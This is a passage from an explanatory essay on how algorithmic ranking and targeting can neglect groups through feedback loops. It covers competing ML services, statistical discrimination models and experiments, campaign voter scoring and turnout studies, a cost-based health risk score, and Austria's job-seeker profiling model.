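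If those shares held, the minority group would eventually be twice as large under the retention equation, at 6.7 times the number of newcomers per round instead of 3.3. But nobody observed users leaving over several rounds. The researchers put the survey answers into the equation and simulated the rest, because a live experiment would have cost too much. The participants were also copying somebody else's tweets, and their answers may not match what they would actually do.

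The method's main weakness is that it can't distinguish a neglected minority from bad data. Mislabeled examples and deliberate sabotage also produce high losses, so the method may give them extra weight. Standard ways of handling outliers instead discard the cases that fit worst, which could include the minority. When the paper appeared, it was an open question whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using their method for loans or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination.

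### When users can switch to a competitor

Someone who gives up on one service may find another that suits them better. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2020) simulates several services that each start with a small random sample of data. Users arrive one at a time and choose a service, and only that service learns from them. A setting controls how much more likely users are to choose a service that predicts correctly for them.

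Services stay much alike when users choose among them at random, but when users choose well, each service drifts toward the people it happened to serve slightly better at the start. In one test, four small neural networks competed to recognize five hand postures, and nearly every network ended up good at just one. In another, with eight networks and census data on income, one network came to specialize in men and another in women. The companies need not intend this. In Stanford HAI's *When Algorithms Compete, Who Wins?* (2020), Ginart attributes the specialization to "the feedback dynamics of the competition".

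Specialized services were less accurate on the general population than services with the same amount of data from random users. That might not matter to users who can tell which service suits them, and having more services to choose from helped at first. But each extra service leaves the others with less data. In the hand-posture test with a different learning method, the quality of the predictions users received peaked at 16 services. Ginart and colleagues prove that such a peak exists under certain conditions. In their worked example, it appears when users are roughly two to seven times as likely to choose a service that predicts correctly for them as one that predicts incorrectly.

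A competitor could therefore serve a group that one service has lost, as long as it starts out reasonably good at serving that group. But the model assumes that every user is served by some provider, so this result is much less reassuring in markets like lending, where every provider can refuse the same applicant.

### Workers who don't train for jobs they won't get

People may also change their behavior before they apply. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) showed that employers can hold correct but unequal beliefs about two groups that started out identical if workers decide whether to train based on how they expect employers to treat them.

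Suppose workers belong to two groups, green and purple, with the same abilities and training costs. Workers must train to qualify for a better job, but employers see only a worker's color and test result. Qualified workers pass the test 90% of the time and unqualified ones 20% of the time. An employer gains as much from promoting a qualified worker as it loses from promoting an unqualified one, so it promotes anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. In each group, 10% of workers will train whatever happens, 50% will train if it raises their chance of promotion by at least 50 percentage points, and the other 40% never will.

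If employers believe that 60% of green workers are qualified, a green worker who passes the test is 87% likely to be qualified and gets promoted. Training raises a green worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 90%, so 60% of them train, as the employers believed. If employers believe that 10% of purple workers are qualified, a purple worker who passes is 33% likely to be qualified and doesn't get promoted. Training therefore doesn't improve a purple worker's chance of promotion, so only 10% train, which again matches the employers' belief.

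Coate and Loury's general model uses a test with many possible scores. Let π be the share of a group that employers believe to be qualified, and s*(π) the score they require given that belief. A belief confirms itself if

π = G(w × [Fᵤ(s*(π)) − F_q(s*(π))]).

F_q(s) and Fᵤ(s) are the shares of qualified and unqualified workers who score below s, so the term in square brackets is how much training raises a worker's chance of promotion. Multiplying it by w, the value of the better job to a worker, gives the expected benefit of training. G is the share of workers whose training costs no more than this benefit. When the equation has more than one solution, employers can hold a different self-confirming belief about each group. Coate and Loury prove that, under mild assumptions, the equation has at least two solutions above zero when w is large enough.

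Exploration alone would not fix this. An employer who promoted some purple workers as an experiment would find that two-thirds of those who had passed the test were unqualified. The experiment would not encourage others to train, either, because workers in the model decide before they know which employer they will meet. Employers would have to change together, or the government would have to step in. Coate and Loury make an exception for a firm whose own staff train in the hope of promotion there, because it could test its beliefs by changing its promotion standards and seeing how the staff respond.

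Both sides lose from the bad outcome, since purple workers miss out on better jobs and employers have fewer qualified people to promote. One possible remedy is to require employers to promote both groups at the same rate. Coate and Loury found that this sometimes permanently ends the difference in employers' beliefs about the two groups. Roughly speaking, it works if the test is a poor indicator of who has trained.

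In other cases, requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate backfires. Suppose 90% of workers are green and employers promote 62% of them. Employers still expect little of purple workers, so to match that rate they promote every purple worker who passes and nearly half of those who fail. Training now raises a purple worker's chance of promotion from 58% to 95%. The 50% of purple workers who would train for a larger gain don't train for this one, so only 10% train and the employers' low expectations remain correct.

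### Tests with students of the game and with cashiers

In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018), people played a simpler version of this game as workers and firms, who were matched at random. Workers gained from investing only if a firm hired them. Hiring was worthwhile for a firm only if the worker was at least two-thirds likely to have invested. Everyone could see recent hiring and investment rates for green and purple workers.

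In the first stage, purple workers had to pay more to invest. The researchers then made the costs equal, but in almost all sessions firms kept hiring purple workers less often, and purple workers kept investing less. In the third stage, firms got a subsidy for hiring purple workers, and the gap nearly disappeared, but it came back when the subsidy ended. Only a subsidy twice as long had any lasting effect, and even then the groups remained unequal. The firms' stated beliefs about purple workers had hardly changed during the subsidy, which helps explain why the firms went back to their old choices.

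The result depends on the game's rules. Dianat and colleagues report that an experiment by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd followed Coate and Loury's model more closely, with workers investing to do better on a test. Those workers invested more after the affirmative-action policy ended than while it was in place. A guaranteed job makes investing less necessary in that experiment, but more attractive in the game with green and purple workers.

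*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2016) provides further evidence from new cashiers in a French grocery chain. The cashiers worked under different managers on different days, on nearly random schedules, which made it possible to compare each cashier's work across managers. The researchers measured managers' bias with an Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to detect associations between groups and good or bad qualities. When minority cashiers worked with biased managers, they were absent more often, stayed for less time, scanned items more slowly, and took longer between customers. Other cashiers showed no such pattern.

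On average, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well, but on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers did significantly better than majority cashiers. A company that looked only at the averages would have underrated them. The likely reason is that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort. This is good evidence that a manager's treatment can lower performance, but it concerns day-to-day effort under human managers. It doesn't show that workers gave up on training or that an algorithm learned from the results.

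### Retraining on people whom the rule has changed

Coate and Loury's employers use a test that works equally well on both groups. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, let the test work differently for different groups. In their model, an institution applies one rule to everyone, people decide whether to train given that rule, and the institution then updates the rule to suit the people it now faces.

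Two equally large groups take a test scored from 0 to 100. In the first group, qualified people score from 50 to 100 and unqualified people score below 50. In the second group, the dividing line is 80. Training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each group, and acceptance is worth 0.5 to each person, so half of each group would train if the institution could judge everyone perfectly. The institution gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one.

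| Cutoff | First group that trains | Second group that trains | What the institution does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 31% | Keeps the cutoff |
| 55 | 45% | 34% | Lowers it to 50 |
| 70 | 30% | 44% | Raises it to 80 |
| 80 | 20% | 50% | Keeps the cutoff |

At a cutoff of 80, the test rejects 60% of the first group's qualified members, so few of the group's members train. At 50, the test accepts many unqualified members of the second group, who have less reason to train. Each cutoff is the institution's best choice given how people have responded to it. A cutoff of about 62 would lead 38% of each group to train, but a small error in either direction would move the institution toward 50 or 80. Liu and colleagues prove that two stable but unequal outcomes, with a more equal but unstable one between them, can also arise when the groups are mirror images of each other and neither has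 an inherent disadvantage.

The institution in this model knows exactly how its rule performs on everyone, including the people it rejects. Unequal outcomes therefore persist even when no data about rejected people is missing, and collecting more data would not correct them.

Separate rules for each group help in this example, because a cutoff of 50 for the first group and 80 for the second would judge everyone correctly. Half of each group would then train. Liu and colleagues prove that separate rules work whenever a perfect rule exists for each group. Real tests are never perfect, and a group that starts with few qualified members can stay that way under its own strict rule, when a shared rule would have encouraged more of its members to train.

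Liu and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulation based on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, adding made-up investment costs. Separate rules for each group raised the share of White and Asian people who invested in being able to repay and lowered it for Black and Hispanic people, in each case by less than 3 percentage points. Other assumptions about costs produced much larger changes. The researchers warn against treating these simulations as policy advice, since real borrowers can default because of events they can't control.

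Lowering the cost of training is more dependable. Liu and colleagues prove that, even with an imperfect test, a subsidy always creates a possible outcome in which more of the group is qualified, though they can't guarantee that the group will reach it. In the credit simulation, subsidies for Black borrowers generally raised their investment. But very large subsidies made their investment rise and fall in a cycle with a lower average, and also reduced investment among other groups.

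## Campaign outreach and the voters nobody contacts

Election campaigns provide unusually good evidence on whether neglect changes people, because researchers can choose at random who gets a visit and then look up who voted. US states record who voted in each election, though not for whom, so a campaign can check turnout even among people it never contacted. It therefore learns more about the people it passes over than a lender does, but it can't see whether those who stayed home would have voted if somebody had knocked on their door.

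### From voter file to contact list

A campaign starts with the *voter file*, a state's list of its registered voters. Arizona's file gives each voter's name, address, telephone number, birth year, occupation, party preference and voting history, according to Justia's *Voter Registration List Laws*, a legal reference guide. *Voter Data, Democratic Inequality, and the Risk of Political Violence* (Ross and Spencer, 2024) counts 46 states that sell or give voting histories to candidates and parties.

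The campaign, its party or a data vendor then gives each person two scores. The turnout score estimates how likely the person is to vote, and the support score estimates how likely they are to favor the candidate. Ross and Spencer report that turnout scores depend almost entirely on past voting. Support scores can be nearly as simple. Vendors add consumer data such as magazine subscriptions, but Huxley (2026), who has built such models for campaigns, reports in *Why You Should Do Away With Fancy Models* that often most of the predictive power comes from voting in a party's primary and very little from income and education.

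Finally, the campaign picks a cut-off that fits its budget. Suppose that, in a two-candidate race, a visit raises anyone's chance of voting by 3 percentage points. Visiting 100 people who are each 90% likely to favor the candidate adds 3 votes on average, 2.7 for the candidate and 0.3 for the opponent, for a net gain of 2.4. If they are only 62% likely to favor the candidate, the net gain is about 0.7. The support score therefore helps the campaign decide whom to visit. The turnout score is less useful because it predicts whether people will vote, not how much a visit would change their chance of voting.

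Even a good score can be used for the wrong goal. Huxley writes that parties build their models for statewide races and then give them to local candidates. A local candidate in a safe district mainly needs volunteers, but ends up calling the people a statewide campaign would want to persuade.

A single missed election can push someone below the cut-off. In a hypothetical scoring rule, everybody starts at 10% and gains 20 points for each of the last four elections in which they voted. The campaign visits likely supporters who score at least 50%. A nurse who voted in the first and last of those four scores exactly 50%. She then misses an election because of a double shift, and her oldest vote drops out of the four-election window. Her score is now 30%, so the campaign doesn't visit her before the next election. If she misses three more elections, her score falls to 10%.

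Ross and Spencer describe the same cycle, and add that inflexible jobs, illness and clerical errors more often stop poor people than rich people from voting. A strategist quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Is It Time to Rethink Your Voter Universe?* also argues that targeting only likely voters perpetuates low turnout, particularly in local elections. But unlike a rejected borrower, the nurse can escape the cycle, because if she votes without any encouragement, the state records it and her score rises.

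### What happened when states released voting histories

Pazzanese (2026), in *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns*, reports from a discussion with two veteran strategists that campaigns organized their work mostly by precinct before 2004. Canvassers who visit every house in a friendly neighborhood also meet people who rarely vote. A list of individuals lets them skip those people. Such lists became easier to get after the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which required states to keep computerized statewide registration lists. Twenty states disclosed voting histories by 2004, and another 16 began doing so in 2010.

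Ross and Spencer examined whether campaigns in those states then contacted fewer poor people. They used the Cooperative Election Study, a national survey that asked about 55,000 people per round whether a candidate, party or other organization had contacted them. Nationally, the richest fifth were 16 percentage points more likely than the poorest fifth to report contact in 2006. The gap grew to 27 points in 2010 and 28 in 2014, then narrowed to 20 in 2016.

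The main analysis uses 148,016 survey responses to compare the 16 states that began disclosing in 2010 with the 20 that already did. In the 16 states, contact with the poor fell by 7% in the first election after the change, only months later, and by another 20% by 2014. Contact with the rich did not fall in the same way, and disclosure came with a 10% increase in the gap in contact between the two groups.

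The article writes these changes as percentages, but they are probably percentage points. It also uses a percent sign for the national gap, which is a difference between two percentages. A rise in that gap from 16 to 27 points would be almost 70% in relative terms, so a 10% increase in the 16 states makes more sense as 10 points.

The drop in contact with the poor looks less like an effect of the new laws when the 16 states that changed their laws are compared with the 20 that didn't. Ross and Spencer report that the two groups looked nearly identical, and that their contact rates were already similar before the laws changed. If the groups were alike both before and after, contact with the poor must have fallen about as much in the states where the law stayed the same. National parties and vendors may have spread the new targeting methods everywhere at about the same time.

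Only Nebraska and Hawaii kept voting histories private throughout the period. The share of poor people whom campaigns contacted was about 10 percentage points higher there than in other states, and the gap between rich and poor was about 8 points smaller. Ross and Spencer give these differences little weight because two states are too few to represent the rest. The 2008 survey also lacked the question about contact, so they couldn't compare presidential elections before and after the 2010 changes.

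They acknowledge that they have not proved that disclosure causes unequal contact, but argue that the correlation matters more than which one causes the other. I disagree, at least for a state deciding whether to close its files, because closing them would achieve little if something else causes the gap in contact. Their survey evidence shows that campaigns reach the poor less often, and that the gap was wider in the early 2010s than in 2006.

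### Whether a visit changes this election and the next

Unequal contact affects turnout only if contact makes people vote. Gerber, Green and Shachar (2003), in *Voting May Be Habit-Forming*, tested this with 25,200 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, before the November 1998 election. They randomly assigned some voters to receive a visit and others one to three postcards urging them to vote.

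*Voting and Habit Formation in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, reports that turnout was 3 percentage points higher among people on the canvassers' list, from a base of 48.1%. The canvassers never reached some of those people, so the effect on those who answered the door was presumably larger. Three postcards raised turnout by 1.5 points.

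A whole campaign can raise turnout more than a single visit can. Enos and Fowler (2015) estimate that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the states they targeted most, mainly through traditional ground campaigning. They also found no sign that additional contacts became less effective.

The New Haven researchers then checked who voted in the 1999 city election. People on the 1998 canvassing list were still 1.1 percentage points more likely to vote, and those who had received three postcards were 1.9 points more likely. From such differences, the researchers estimated that 63.3% of the people whom the experiment had persuaded to vote in 1998 voted again in 1999, compared with 16.6% of similar people who had not voted in 1998.

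This estimate assumes that a visit or postcard in 1998 affected the 1999 election only by getting people to vote in 1998. For visits, about 37% of the added votes appear to have carried over (1.1 divided by 3). For the three postcards, the same calculation gives 127% (1.9 divided by 1.5), which is impossible under that assumption because 100 additional voters can't cast 127 additional votes a year later. With effects this small, the result could easily be due to chance, or the postcards may have directly affected turnout in 1999. Voting probably does make people more likely to vote again, but the 47-point difference is a rough estimate from one city.

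In most places, campaigns could also make voting look like a habit when it isn't, by contacting people who voted last time. This is less likely in New Haven, where J-PAL reports only modest campaigning and no significant door-to-door canvassing in either year. Elsewhere, voting could both form a habit and attract more campaign visits.

Unequal contact could explain part of the turnout gap between rich and poor, which Ross and Spencer put at about 30 percentage points in every federal election for half a century. In 2020, 83% of citizens with family incomes above $100,000 reported voting, compared with 53% of those with incomes below $30,000.

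For a rough calculation, suppose a campaign reaches 65% of people in a state, the average rate in the survey, and raises turnout by 8 points entirely through contact. Turnout among the people reached would then rise by about 12 points. If rich and poor people respond equally, a 27-point gap in contact between them would create a turnout gap of about 3 points. If 47% of added votes carry over from each election to the next, the total would eventually be about 6 points.

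So contact could plausibly account for a tenth to a fifth of the gap in a heavily targeted state, and less elsewhere. Most of the gap needs another explanation, especially since it existed long before campaigns scored individuals. Ross and Spencer mention education and resources.

### Whether infrequent voters respond

The rough calculation assumed that everyone responds equally, but campaigns often skip infrequent voters because they think visits don't work on them. Ryan Enos, Anthony Fowler and Lynn Vavreck tested that belief by combining 24 experiments on 1.2 million people. They estimated each person's chance of voting without any contact, based on whether similar people in the control group had voted. They then compared the effects of visits, letters and calls on people with different chances of voting.

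*Get out the vote interventions increase inequality in voter turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2014) uses an experiment in a 2006 Michigan primary as its main example. Researchers mailed people a list showing which of their neighbors had voted and implied that they would share the recipients' own voting records too. The mailing raised turnout by about 2 percentage points among those least likely to vote and by nearly 12 points among those who were much more likely to vote.

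That experiment was unusually powerful. An early version of the combined study, in a Harvard dissertation by Fowler, covers 26 treatments and shows a much smaller average difference between likely and unlikely voters. The average treatment raised turnout by 3.3 points for a person with a typical chance of voting, and the effect grew by 0.4 points for each standard deviation above that. Turnout would therefore rise by about 2.5 points among people two standard deviations below the average and 4.1 points among people two above it. Eighteen treatments worked better on likelier voters, but only nine of those differences were statistically significant. Two treatments worked significantly better on less likely voters.

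A difference this small is a poor reason to ignore infrequent voters. Whom to contact also depends on the election. Fowler cites an analysis of 11 canvassing experiments by Arceneaux and Nickerson, who advise campaigns to target frequent voters in quiet elections and infrequent voters in prominent ones. A reminder may be enough to get someone who rarely votes to the polls in a presidential election, but it is unlikely to be enough in a quiet primary.

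*Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality?* (Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 122 experiments with 256 treatments, sorting people into five groups by their chance of voting. The middle groups responded most, like the students with middling chances in the financial-aid experiment, partly because canvassers and callers reached fewer of the least likely voters. The most likely voters were easy to reach, but contact changed their behavior the least. The pattern held only in the United States, so the least likely voters need not respond weakly everywhere.

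Tomas-Valiente and colleagues also disagree with Enos and Fowler about inequality, partly because the two teams measure it differently. Enos and Fowler compare turnout rates, so inequality grows if frequent voters gain more percentage points than infrequent ones. Tomas-Valiente and colleagues look at each group's share of the electorate, which a few extra points change more for a group that hardly votes. In their invented example, half of citizens have only a 10% chance of voting, and a treatment raises everyone's chance by 6 points. The last column adds a calculation in which the campaign contacts only the top three groups.

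| Chance of voting without contact | Share of citizens | Share of voters, no campaign | Share of voters, everyone contacted | Share of voters, top three groups contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 15% | 25% | 23% | 26% |
| 70% | 10% | 23% | 21% | 24% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 13% | 15% |

When the campaign contacts everyone, the least likely voters become a larger part of the electorate, and would even if the effect of contact rose from 2 points in the bottom group to 4 points in the top one. Their share shrinks if the campaign applies a cut-off. Tomas-Valiente and colleagues find that mobilization reduces inequality on average, but they analyzed experiments in which researchers chose at random whom to contact, so the result doesn't carry over to campaigns that leave out the least likely voters.

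Different methods might also work better on infrequent voters. Ross and Spencer object that most experiments try the same canvassing on everyone. They cite work by Lisa García Bedolla and Melissa Michelson indicating that canvassers from marginalized communities, who can speak to local concerns, are quite effective with infrequent voters and nonvoters. If that is right, when a campaign tests a standard script on infrequent voters and gives up, the poor result mostly reflects the script. Recruiting local canvassers takes time and money, though, and a campaign that ends on election day gets little of the benefit from a new voting habit.

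### People who are missing from the files

A campaign can't use turnout scores to find people who are missing from its voter list. In *Politically Invisible in America*, Jackman and Spahn (2021) compared a high-quality random sample of the US population with several voter and marketing lists. At least 11% of adult citizens were on none of the lists, and another 12% did not live at their listed address. Two in five Black and Hispanic citizens could not be reached through these lists, compared with 18% of white citizens.

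Unreachable people were poorer, less engaged in politics and much less likely to report contact from a campaign. They also favored Barack Obama over Mitt Romney by 73 to 27, so the findings date from around the 2012 election. Democratic campaigns were therefore missing many likely supporters because campaign lists had no usable record of them, not because a model had scored them badly. Better predictions from the same lists would not have found them.

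Election offices can also lose track of people who were once on the list. *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters* describes how Rhode Island mails voters when they register or update their details, and marks them "inactive" if the mail comes back. In December 2023 the state had 43,766 inactive voters, 6% of its roll. Federal law lets states remove people who don't answer a change-of-address notice and then don't vote through the next two federal general elections. Someone who has moved and doesn't vote can therefore get a lower score and later be removed from the roll.

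### Changing what campaigns know or what they gain

Ross and Spencer expect a ban on releasing voting histories to fail, because campaigns would keep their old lists for years and then predict turnout from other data, such as income and education. A poor person who votes regularly has a high turnout score now, but could get a low one if the score were based on those data. Outside groups also use voting histories to check that states remove the right people from their rolls. Ross and Spencer instead recommend that states bar campaigns from matching voter files with other government data. They also suggest licenses that forbid users to combine voting histories with estimates of party support or commercial data.

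These limits would make it harder to predict whom someone supports, but they would barely affect the turnout score, which is based mainly on past voting data that campaigns would still have. Governments probably can't order campaigns to visit more people, because courts are likely to treat canvassing as protected speech. Ross and Spencer therefore put more hope in paying campaigns to contact a wider range of people.

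Seattle adopted one such scheme in 2015. The city sends every registered voter four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. The candidates exchange them for public money. In theory, this makes a poor resident as valuable to a fundraiser as a rich one. According to an evaluation that Ross and Spencer cite, participation rose in every demographic group, but it rose most among white, older and higher-income residents and regular voters. Ross and Spencer explain that when everyone has a voucher, campaigns collect from the people they already know how to reach.

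Some proposals would send vouchers only to inactive or first-time voters, so campaigns could get the money only by finding those people. This version is more promising because it changes which people are worth contacting. But it needs the same voting histories that campaigns use to exclude people, and it would still miss citizens who have never registered. No evaluation yet shows whether it works.

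Another proposal is a cash grant for any party whose turnout exceeds its average over the last three comparable elections. A party that averaged 2.5 million votes in a state's past three midterms, for example, would earn the grant by getting more than that. But population growth or an exciting race could push turnout over the threshold without any extra effort by the party. A party that did make an effort would look for the cheapest additional votes, and the experiments suggest that those come from people with middling turnout scores. A bonus for each person who votes after missing several elections would give parties more reason to contact people with low scores.

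### AI in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 campaigns, AI's documented uses have more to do with talking to voters than with choosing whom to contact. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, from October 2026, reports that a growing number of campaigns were using chatbots to text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat whose congressional campaign in heavily Republican West Virginia used them, told CBS News that the chatbots were a way to make people feel listened to.

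The lists seem to have changed less. The strategists in Pazzanese's report, Doug Sosnik and Sara Fagen, said in September 2026 that campaigns' use of data had changed very little since 2008. Sosnik expected 2028 to be "the first AI campaign". Huxley's account from the same month, in which primary voting drives the scores, is also consistent with little change.

Cheap automated conversations could weaken the financial case for a cut-off. A campaign that can afford only 10,000 visits has to leave most people out, but it might text everyone whose number it has. Whether it does will depend partly on how it values the replies, and texts won't reach people whose numbers are missing or out of date.

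Sosnik and Fagen also expect pollsters to use AI to build "synthetic" groups of voters, particularly to stand in for people who avoid politics or don't answer the phone. This could make an untested error harder to notice. A campaign can ask a simulated nonvoter what would get them to the polls, but it can check the answer only by contacting real nonvoters.

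## Public services that rank people by cost or chance of success

A campaign that skips people who rarely vote is still pursuing its goal of winning, but a public service that ranks people can end up neglecting those it exists to help. Often the service can't observe what it cares about, so it predicts something in its files instead, such as a hospital's bills or an employment office's records of who found work. When the recorded quantity doesn't match the service's purpose, its objective is misaimed, and a more accurate model won't fix that.

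### Four targets and four people

Imagine a public program that offers a personal coach to people who have lost their jobs through illness. It could rank applicants by *past cost*, meaning what their medical care cost last year, or by *likely success*, their chance of finding a job with a coach's help. It could also rank them by *need*, measured here by their number of serious health conditions, or by *uplift*, the amount by which a coach would raise their chance of finding a job. Four invented applicants come out in a different order each time:

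| Applicant | Past cost | Likely success | Need | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $9,000 (1st) | 35% (3rd) | 3 conditions (2nd) | 5 points (3rd) |
| Ben | $1,000 (4th) | 88% (1st) | 1 condition (4th) | 3 points (4th) |
| Carla | $2,000 (3rd) | 15% (4th) | 5 conditions (1st) | 10 points (2nd) |
| Dev | $4,000 (2nd) | 65% (2nd) | 2 conditions (3rd) | 25 points (1st) |

Each target puts a different person first, even though every number in the table is correct. If the program has two coaches and ranks people by uplift, the coaches go to Dev and Carla and add 0.35 jobs on average. Ranking by cost adds 0.30, by likely success 0.28, and by need 0.15. Carla is the sickest of the four, but she gets no coach if the program ranks by cost or likely success. Her costs are low because she lives two hours from the nearest clinic and rarely goes.

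Uplift also depends on what the program counts. The last column counts only jobs, and gives a job for Carla the same weight as a job for Dev. If the program gave Carla's job more than 2.5 times the weight of Dev's, she would come first.

### A health score that predicted cost

The best-known case is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for high-risk care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so the software ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors decided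 whether to enroll the others above the 55th percentile.

Black and White patients with the same predicted-cost score went on to have about the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care.

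They then simulated a fairer cutoff. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. Black patients then made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, up from 17.7%.

Low spending on a patient can also keep her predicted cost low. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and the program takes anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000. One patient's predicted cost is $10,500, but the other's is $8,700 because she has had less care. The first gets a nurse, who books tests and follow-up visits that add to her recorded costs. The second continues to get less care, so her recorded costs and her next predicted cost stay low.

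It is unclear how strong this loop is in practice. Good care can prevent expensive hospital stays, so a successful program could eventually lower the scores of the patients it serves. A neglected patient can also have an emergency that raises their costs, but by then the program has missed the chance to prevent it. The study compared how sick patients were at each score but did not measure how enrollment changed later scores.

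### What changing the label achieved

The remedy is to change the label that the model learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, each with a different label, and compared the 3% of patients that each model scored highest. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

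Changing the label therefore nearly doubled the Black share, but left it far below the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation swapped patients according to how sick they actually were, while a model has to predict sickness from earlier records. So 26.7% is probably a more realistic estimate of what a hospital could achieve by relabeling.

The researchers also took their findings to the software's manufacturer. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the company confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which Chicago Booth says reduced the bias by 86% on one measure (84% in the original paper). At equal scores, Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients under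 the old label, and 7,758 more under the new one. The new scores therefore reflected illness much better, but these figures don't measure how many more patients got into a program or whether their health improved.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the main study covers one algorithm at one academic medical center. The manufacturer's test makes it likely that the same product had the same problem elsewhere, but other companies' scores need to be tested separately. Those tests may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for finding biased labels and choosing better ones, and tests it on the same three labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with equal numbers from each group.

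Adding more information about each patient can make a model worse if it is trained to predict the wrong outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that a model should leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, the recorded outcome rises with it while the true outcome falls, or the reverse. For example, people who live far from a clinic might be slightly sicker but cost less. Including distance would then improve the prediction of cost but move Carla, who lives far away, down a list that is supposed to rank patients by illness.

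Counting chronic conditions has a similar weakness. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so someone who never sees a doctor can look healthy. The new label reduces the dependence on past care but doesn't remove it. Cost is sometimes the right thing to predict, as in *risk adjustment*, which compensates insurers for enrolling people with higher expected costs.

### Austria's three groups of job seekers

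Employment offices often predict a job seeker's chance of finding work, and many give the most help to the people with the worst prospects. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, instead planned to concentrate help on people with middling prospects. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the AMS's model from official documents. The model sorted people into three groups based on their work history, the local job market, and characteristics such as age, gender, citizenship, education, health and care duties.

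| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A, high | Over 66% for at least 3 months of work within 7 months | Less, because they will probably find a job anyway |
| B, medium | Everyone else | The most |
| C, low | Under 25% for at least 6 months of work within 2 years | Less, with an outside organization taking over supervision |

The AMS justified this by saying that, in its experience, expensive programs did not significantly improve the job chances of people in groups A and C. That claim is about uplift, but the model predicted only each person's chance of finding a job. In the coaching example, the chances without a coach are 85% for Ben, 40% for Dev, 30% for Ana and 5% for Carla. Leaving aside the different time periods, Ben would be in group A and Carla in group C, so the coaches would go to Dev and Ana. This is better than ranking by likely success, but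 Ana would get a coach instead of Carla, even though a coach would help Carla twice as much.

Sources disagree about how much group C would have lost. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) states that its members would get no support measures from the AMS itself. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, which draws on a 2025 court ruling, reports that they kept access to 90–95% of measures but not to expensive specialized training. The second account is more specific and fits the AMS's stated aim of saving on costly programs. Losing that training could still matter a great deal to someone whose old occupation has disappeared.

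Achterhold and colleagues point out that the model learned from people whom advisers had already been helping. A job seeker's predicted 70% chance might therefore include the benefit of a course that similar people usually took. If the AMS put that person in group A and withheld the course, the true chance could be lower than 70%, as happened with survival in the radiotherapy example.

### How well the Austrian model worked

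Achterhold and colleagues also ran the first empirical test of the model. They applied published coefficients for the seven-month prediction to data on young job seekers in Vienna. The AUC was only 0.65, and the model misclassified about a third of them, roughly as many as if it had predicted that nobody would find work. Out of every 1,000 job seekers, roughly 330 found work. The model put about 100 people in group A, predicting that they would find work, but only half of them did. It missed around 280 others who found work.

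The company that built the model reported a precision of between 80% and 91% for selected groups in 2018, compared with 50% in the Vienna test. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that turn out to be correct. The two results cover different people, and the test reconstructed one part of a system with 96 separate models, but 50% is still a poor result for the people in the test.

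However, the errors would probably not have deprived those people of any support. The reconstructed model's age categories stop at 24, and Allhutter and colleagues report that the AMS had promised full support to everyone under 25, whichever group they were in. The test is therefore better evidence about the model's accuracy than about the harm it would have done.

Public criticism focused on how the system treated women. An example model that the AMS published lowered a person's score for being a woman, and counted care duties only against women. The AMS answered that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labor market. A lower score can move a woman from group A to B, where she gets more help, or from B to C, where she gets less.

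In the version for young people, being a woman raised the score. About 40% of the women in the Vienna data found work, compared with 30% of the men, and the model exaggerated this difference. It therefore wrongly put women in group A more often than it did men. Standard statistical corrections narrowed the gap but made the model somewhat less accurate. Achterhold and colleagues caution that women might have found work more often because they took more short-term jobs. In that case the corrected model would still predict the wrong thing, since someone who works for three months can become unemployed again.

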